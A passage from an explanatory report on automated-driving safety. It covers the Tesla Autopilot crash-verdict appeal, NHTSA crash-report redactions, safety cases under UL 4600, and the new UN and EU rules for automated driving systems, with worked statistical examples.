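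Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and business groups supported the appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that such verdicts will deter makers from adding safety features. It also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will brake unnecessarily more often. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states want the court to throw out the judgment or cap punitive damages at about $128 million, three times the compensatory award.

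In response to Tesla's appeal, the plaintiffs told the Eleventh Circuit that the jury had heard enough to conclude that the Tesla driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the $243 million verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

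### What the public files contain

Few crashes reach a jury. For the others, the main public source is the reports that manufacturers must file under a standing order NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. Manufacturers must report a driver-assistance crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. An amendment in June 2025 gave manufacturers five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was a towed vehicle.

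Three more fatal crashes came to light in these filings in November 2026 (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). In one, before dawn on 31 May near Naples, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 carrying five young men hit an overturned lorry on a motorway and a driver who had stopped to help. Three people died.

UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, relaying Electrek's reporting, describes Tesla's filing. The filing lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and gives a speed of 71 mph, though not necessarily the speed at impact. Tesla withheld the software version and its description of the crash as confidential business information, so the public cannot tell whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, whether it detected the lorry, or whether anyone braked. The system may not have been on at impact, since a car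 at 71 mph covers almost a kilometre in 30 seconds.

Tesla also withheld details of a September crash in California in which a Model Y left the road, hit a tree and caught fire, killing three people. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* rightly notes that an engaged system does not prove that software caused either crash.

When details of a crash are withheld, the public may be unable to tell whether a driver-assistance system failed or worked as designed. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped on motorways in Florida and Arizona and were hit by other vehicles in fatal crashes. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* suggests that the software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. But the cars may have stopped as designed because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill. Tesla's description of the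 Florida crash might show which explanation is right, but it is not public.

Crash totals are hard to interpret too. Tesla accounts for 85 percent of the driver-assistance reports, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*, partly because its cars report many crashes automatically. Tesla's monthly total rose from 207 in May 2026 to 264 in September. The increase might reflect worse software, more cars or more use, and the data collected under the order do not include the distance driven.

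Even an estimate of distance may not allow a fair comparison. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. Tesla's own figure for American drivers is one minor crash per 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often. But by the same measure, Waymo's driverless cars, at one crash per 98,000 miles, would appear to crash more than twice as often as human drivers. The human and robotaxi figures probably count different crashes, since the robotaxi reports include very minor ones. The reports can also change. Tesla first listed one July 2025 crash as property damage only, then in December added an injury requiring hospital treatment.

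### Reasons for secrecy

According to Artvoice, Tesla withheld the crash description in 99.9 percent of 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 public documents in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility were either completely redacted or requests for redaction.

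Carmakers have some good reasons to keep crash details confidential. A detailed account of a failure could show rivals how a system works and what its maker is changing. Early reports may be wrong, and camera footage can reveal the movements of owners and bystanders. But these reasons do not justify withholding everything, since rivals can buy a Tesla and read the software version on its screen, and other large carmakers evidently manage to publish their crash descriptions.

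NHTSA receives the full reports and can still act on them, but redaction prevents outsiders from checking its conclusions. Barr's team made such a check and found that the stack figure in the Toyota throttle inquiry was wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the system in use, its software version, the type of road and a short description for every serious crash. The car's owner, the police and the courts could get the detailed data in a form they can read.

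That access also has to be secure. IEEE's group warned NHTSA that outsiders could copy or delete crash data through a car's diagnostic port, and proposed encrypted keys that would still give the owner access. Tesla has tightened its controls, and greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Tighter controls protect the evidence from tampering, but if only the manufacturer can unlock the data, a victim who sues the company must rely on it to produce that evidence.

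### How many crashes it takes

Crash reports can correct a mistaken approval, but counting alone may take many crashes. Suppose a fleet would normally have $B$ serious crashes in some period, and a software update increases the rate by a fraction $r$. By chance alone, the count typically varies by about $\sqrt{B}$. For the $rB$ extra crashes to stand out at twice that variation,

$$rB = 2\sqrt{B}, \quad \text{so} \quad B = \frac{4}{r^2} \quad \text{and} \quad rB = \frac{4}{r}$$

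An update that makes serious crashes 20 percent more frequent would therefore cause about 20 extra crashes before the increase stood out. If the fleet normally has ten serious crashes a month, that would take ten months. In a fleet a tenth of the size, the same 20 extra crashes would take more than eight years. If the update doubled the rate, about four extra crashes would be enough, although the formula is crude for such small numbers. The formula also assumes that the regulator knows the normal crash rate, which requires data on the distance driven with each software version.

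Good descriptions can reveal a problem much sooner. When several Teslas ran red lights at the same junction in Maryland, investigators suspected a repeatable fault without needing 20 crashes. This is a strong argument for publishing descriptions, since an outsider may recognise a pattern the agency has missed.

Field data work best when a mistake is frequent, usually harmless and easy to fix with an update, as false braking often is. When a mistake is rare and deadly, the data come too late for the first victims and sometimes for many others. Benavides Leon died in April 2019, but Tesla did not recall Autopilot for its weak checks on drivers until December 2023. The United Nations rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026 require makers to report on cars in service. This may shorten such delays, but it cannot replace evidence gathered before sale.

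## Can a written safety case stand in for inspection?

The maker of a driverless car must persuade others that it is safe before there are any crash records. The usual method is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, lists the evidence that a safety case for an automated vehicle should contain: a description of the vehicle and how it will operate, the safety analysis, the test results, and proof that the maker manages safety properly. The safety case must also explain why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim.

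A safety case explains why the maker thinks a particular test supports a particular claim, which test reports alone do not. A reviewer can question that reasoning even if they can't see why the car brakes.

### A small example

The claim "the car will not brake hard without cause" is too vague to test, so the maker has to define its terms. It might count braking above 0.25 g as hard, accept up to one unnecessary event per million km, and limit the claim to one software version on paved European roads. These choices can already hide a problem. Braking at 0.2 g in fast traffic might alarm the driver behind, but it would not count as hard braking.

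The maker then divides the claim into smaller ones and states what each depends on:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | How the link could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults rarely apply the brakes | Calculated failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour | The factory builds the parts as designed | A damaged capacitor, as in the Honda recall |
| The software rarely mistakes a harmless scene for an emergency | 3 million km of test driving without an event | Customers' roads resemble the test roads | The test routes had few overpasses |
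| Other systems rarely send a false braking request | Tests with deliberately false requests | Engineers thought of every kind of false request | Cruise control sends a believable one that nobody tested |
| Updates do not make braking worse | Recorded drives replayed through each new version | The recordings suit the new version | The update changes the camera settings |

The argument is that the table lists every way the car could brake without cause, and that the maker has dealt with each one. The completeness of the list is the hardest part to check. For example, the table has no row for an attacker who sends a braking command over the car's data connection, and a reviewer who checked only the four rows would not notice the omission.

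The rows also differ greatly in importance. At an average speed of 50 km/h, a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one event per 5 billion km, or a five-thousandth of the rate the maker has allowed. Nearly all the expected false braking comes from the software's misjudgements. If the file has 500 pages on hardware faults and 20 on misjudgements, the reviewer should still spend most of the time on the misjudgements.

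Small doubts add up as well. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the four rows and in the assumption that there are no others. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

So there is almost a one-in-four chance that at least one step in the argument is wrong, although every step looked convincing. Even then, the car may still be safe, because a wrong step removes the support for a claim without making the claim false.

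### UL 4600 and its indicators

The best-known American standard for safety cases is UL 4600, first issued in 2020 for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who testified about Toyota's throttle software, led the drafting. UL 4600 is voluntary and sets no driving test or pass mark. It lists hazards and common mistakes that a safety case should address, and developers who use it must deal with each required item or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The lists are a good way to catch hazards a developer has overlooked, because people outside the company compiled them.

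UL 4600 also calls for the maker to keep checking the argument after the product is in use, with safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a measurement to a claim and sets a threshold beyond which the maker must treat the claim, or an assumption behind it, as false. In the braking example, the obvious indicator is the number of unnecessary hard brakings per million km. At the permitted rate, a fleet that drives 10 million km a month would average ten a month, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one month in 290. A month with 20 would therefore be a good reason to reopen the second row, even if nobody had crashed.

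Other indicators can give a warning before the claim fails. For example, if the argument relies on the camera and radar rarely being fooled together, the maker can count how often they disagree. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested indicators on SHRP2, a dataset of ordinary driving in the United States that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. An indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning it would rate a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that such an indicator would still raise many false alarms. An automated car may also get into danger in different ways from a human driver.

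The main limitation is that an indicator can test only assumptions that somebody has written down. The maker also normally chooses the thresholds, and has a reason to set them where they will seldom be crossed.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted matching rules for automated driving systems under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to fit vehicles without ordinary driver controls (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*).

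Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). NHTSA could reduce good stability control to two limits on yaw rate and a sideways distance, but nobody has found similar numbers for driving safely through a city.

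The maker must first have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility, supervising suppliers and learning from incidents. An authority audits these procedures. The audit in the steering regulation covers how one system was developed, whereas this one covers how the company acts over the life of the product. A good audit can show that the company is likely to notice its mistakes, but it can't show that a particular car is free of them.

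The maker must then write a safety case for the driving system, organised as claims, arguments and evidence, and support it with simulation, track tests and road tests. Once the cars are in use, the maker must monitor them and report certain events, and the cars must store safety-relevant data.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association, supported adopting the draft but criticized it in detail. The draft required an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company, what qualifications they needed, or who would be responsible if they missed something. The Alliance wants companies to be able to use their own staff, as ISO 26262 allows. Internal reviewers would have easier access to the design, but they could also face pressure to meet their employer's launch date.

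The Alliance also complained that the draft required "sufficient" testing of "reasonably foreseeable" situations without giving numbers, and so created an infinite test space. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in draft guidance from spring 2026 to judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and acknowledged that none of these is enough by itself. The complaint is fair, but a fixed list of tests would tempt carmakers to tune their cars to it. Leaving the numbers open avoids this but makes the result depend on the assessor.

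Some requirements may not get checked at all. In September 2026, the United Kingdom reported that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. This is probably just a drafting problem, but until somebody fixes it, two authorities could reasonably check different things.

### How careful is a careful driver?

Under the new rules, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The rules set no numerical threshold for this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance proposed in July 2026 leaves it to the manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept and does not favor any one method.

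One method compares the car with a model of a good driver, and the result can depend heavily on the model. Suppose a child runs into the road 35 m ahead of a car travelling at 54 km/h. A driver who responds in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 31 m, but one who responds in 1.5 seconds needs 39 m. If the automated car hits the child, it fails by the first standard, but the crash counts as unavoidable by the second. An assessor should therefore ask for results under several reaction times, and for the maker's reason for preferring one.

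The draft also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable, since sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. SAE, an engineers' association, proposed guidance to make the requirement more practical. Under this guidance, if the car is in a collision during the maker's road tests or the authority's tests, the maker must find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show before approval how it has dealt with the problem. Each test crash would then help check the safety case as well as count against the car.

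### Checking the simulator

Simulation can cover far more situations than a test track, but its results are useful only if the simulated car behaves like the real one. Suppose a maker simulates 10,000 pedestrian crossings and the car hits the pedestrian in ten of them, a rate of 0.1 percent. The maker then repeats 50 of the crossings on a track with a dummy and has no collisions. By the formula used earlier for test drives, 50 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 6 percent, so they barely help confirm the simulated rate of 0.1 percent.

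The track runs are more useful for comparing measurements with the simulation. If the simulated car detects the dummy at 42 m and stops 3 m short of it, the real car should do nearly the same. Fifty such comparisons can reveal that the simulator's brakes are too strong or its camera too sharp. But they support the simulation only for conditions similar to those on the track.

The UN rules require the maker to show that its simulation tools are credible, and an authority assesses them. The Alliance objected that the draft even asked for the qualifications of individual staff. The objection is reasonable, because a close match with measurements from a real car is much better evidence than an engineer's qualifications. Other parts of the check are still unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on using a similar approach in other vehicle regulations did not settle what qualifications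 the authorities' assessors need, how to define levels of credibility or how much margin to allow for uncertainty.

The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests, although the 1998 version leaves this to each country. The proposed guidance lets the assessor draw scenarios from the claims in the safety case and test the car inside, at the edge of or outside its design conditions. These tests are the assessor's best chance to get evidence the maker did not select. In the braking example, the assessor would learn more by driving under overpasses in low sun than by repeating the maker's most successful test.

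### Legal effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the 62 members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months. More than half of the members voted on it in June, all in favour, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

European countries and Japan can then use it for type approval. Because countries recognize each other's approvals, a weak review in one could allow the same driving system onto roads in many. Individual members can opt out, and national traffic and transport law determines where an approved vehicle may carry passengers.

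The 1998 version is less binding. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the rules. A member that concludes it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and explain why. The American vote in favour therefore did not require any manufacturer to write a safety case. China is preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

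The Alliance argues that a safety case cannot be part of an American safety standard, because the law requires standards to be objective and to concern the vehicle's performance. It suggests a separate regulation under which NHTSA would review documents and conduct audits without approving cars in advance. On 31 July 2026 the agency opened a consultation, which runs until July 2027, on voluntary guidance for automated driving. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases and safety management.

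A legal duty to finish the safety case before sale would be useful even if no approval were required. The Cybercab was already carrying passengers when NHTSA had to order Tesla to explain how it had certified the car. A dated safety case would let investigators compare the maker's assumptions with what happened, and the maker could not change its reasoning afterward to fit the crash.

### Europe's earlier version

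The European Union already had rules of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers driverless vehicles that operate in a defined area, travel a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. The Commission reasoned that such systems are too complex for performance tests alone, so the maker must also document that its system poses no unreasonable risk and sign a declaration to that effect. It must also run a safety management system and report data from vehicles in use.

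The EU rules define unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. This standard is less strict than the UN's, which is based on a careful driver, because the EU average includes drivers who are tired, drunk or speeding. If average drivers had ten serious crashes per billion km and careful ones had five, an automated car with seven would meet the EU standard but not the UN's. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the EU rules also require makers to consider data on competent and careful drivers, where available, when setting their targets.

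A footnote in the EU rules suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though the maker may use another measure. To support that figure by counting deaths, at 95 percent confidence, a fleet would have to run 30 million hours without one. The EU has limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If a maker registered all 1,500 every January and ran each vehicle 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would reach 30 million hours after about two years and eight months. The authority therefore has to rely on the maker's written argument when it grants approval, and can compare it with a meaningful count only years later.

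The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit for automated parking in March 2026, but not for robotaxis. It also added tests for parking systems, which may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. For example, testers take the smallest object the system is designed to detect and place it on a ramp and behind a bend. The authority sets the pass marks. Conventional tests can cover much of what a car will meet in a car park, so less depends on the written argument.

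The 2022 rules also address part of the problem in the Benavides case, where the plaintiffs needed a hacker to recover Tesla's data. The vehicle must record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, along with the software version, and the data must be easy to read through the standard diagnostic port. The vehicle must also record the reason for each event "as appropriate", so an investigator may learn what the car was braking for. But the list of required data does not include the camera images or other sensor data on which the software based that reason, so the investigator might be unable to check whether it judged the scene correctly.

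### The Nimrod and other warnings

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. A safety case for the Nimrod had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that careful work on it could have prevented the disaster. The safety case did not identify the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct, and it left many hazards unresolved. The people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

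Carmakers face the same temptation when their cars have driven millions of kilometres without incident. An engineer who already believes that the software seldom brakes for shadows will look for confirmation and find 3 million kilometres without trouble sufficient, whereas one told to make the car brake for a shadow would use the same budget to test it under overpasses at sunset. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has criticised safety cases, arguing that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

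Assessors get most of their information from the maker. NASA accepted an incorrect stack figure from Toyota, and Barr's team found the error only by repeating the analysis with the code. In a safety case, that figure would have appeared as evidence, with a reference to the tool that produced it. A safety case can show which claims depend on such a figure, but not that the figure is wrong.

The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft rules call for. The warning is plausible, although carmakers have an interest in lighter review. The Dutch authority's work on Tesla's system included more than 3,000 hours of testing, even though a human still supervises that system.

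Direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is scarce. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the industry's equipment, training and regulator all changed at about the same time, so any later improvement could have come from those changes. If every maker of driverless vehicles has to write a safety case, the effect will be no easier to measure, because there will be no comparison group.

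### Independent challenge and stated doubts

Supporters of safety cases reply that these failures come from bad ones, and that a good one invites criticism. Beside each claim, the author can write the strongest objection, followed by the tests that address it or an admission that nobody has done them. For example, the objection to "the software rarely mistakes a harmless scene for an emergency" might be "unless the sun is low and the road passes under a bridge". This makes the author look for contrary evidence and shows the reviewer where to start. It works only if the company will delay a launch over an unanswered objection.

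Independent review helps too, but the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser who did not block it. The reviewer needs time, the authority to reject the argument, and some evidence from sources other than the maker.

A regulator could measure how well reviewers do. Suppose two teams examine the same safety case separately. One finds 12 serious flaws and the other finds ten, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws there are. That gives an estimate of

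$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The two teams have found 16 flaws between them, which leaves about four unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the flaws that are harder to find. If both rely on the same wrong figure from the maker, neither will find the error and the estimate won't count it. Regulators could also plant known errors in a trial safety case and count how many the reviewers catch. Such studies would test whether reviewers can do what the new rules expect of them, but would not prove that safety cases save lives.

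Publishing safety cases would let more people review them. Outsiders can spot the inconsistent pass mark in the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, because the team published everything. Carmakers won't publish their code, but they could publish their claims, assumptions and indicator thresholds without revealing much about the design.

These remedies protect fairly well against bias and careless work, provided the reviewer is free to test the car. They help less when there is nothing to examine between the system's camera images and the path it chooses. In October 2026 Japan told the UN working group that there is limited visibility into how such end-to-end systems make decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash. It proposed identifying the main issues, considering special requirements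 and then amending the rules. The group that will take this up meets for the first time on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.
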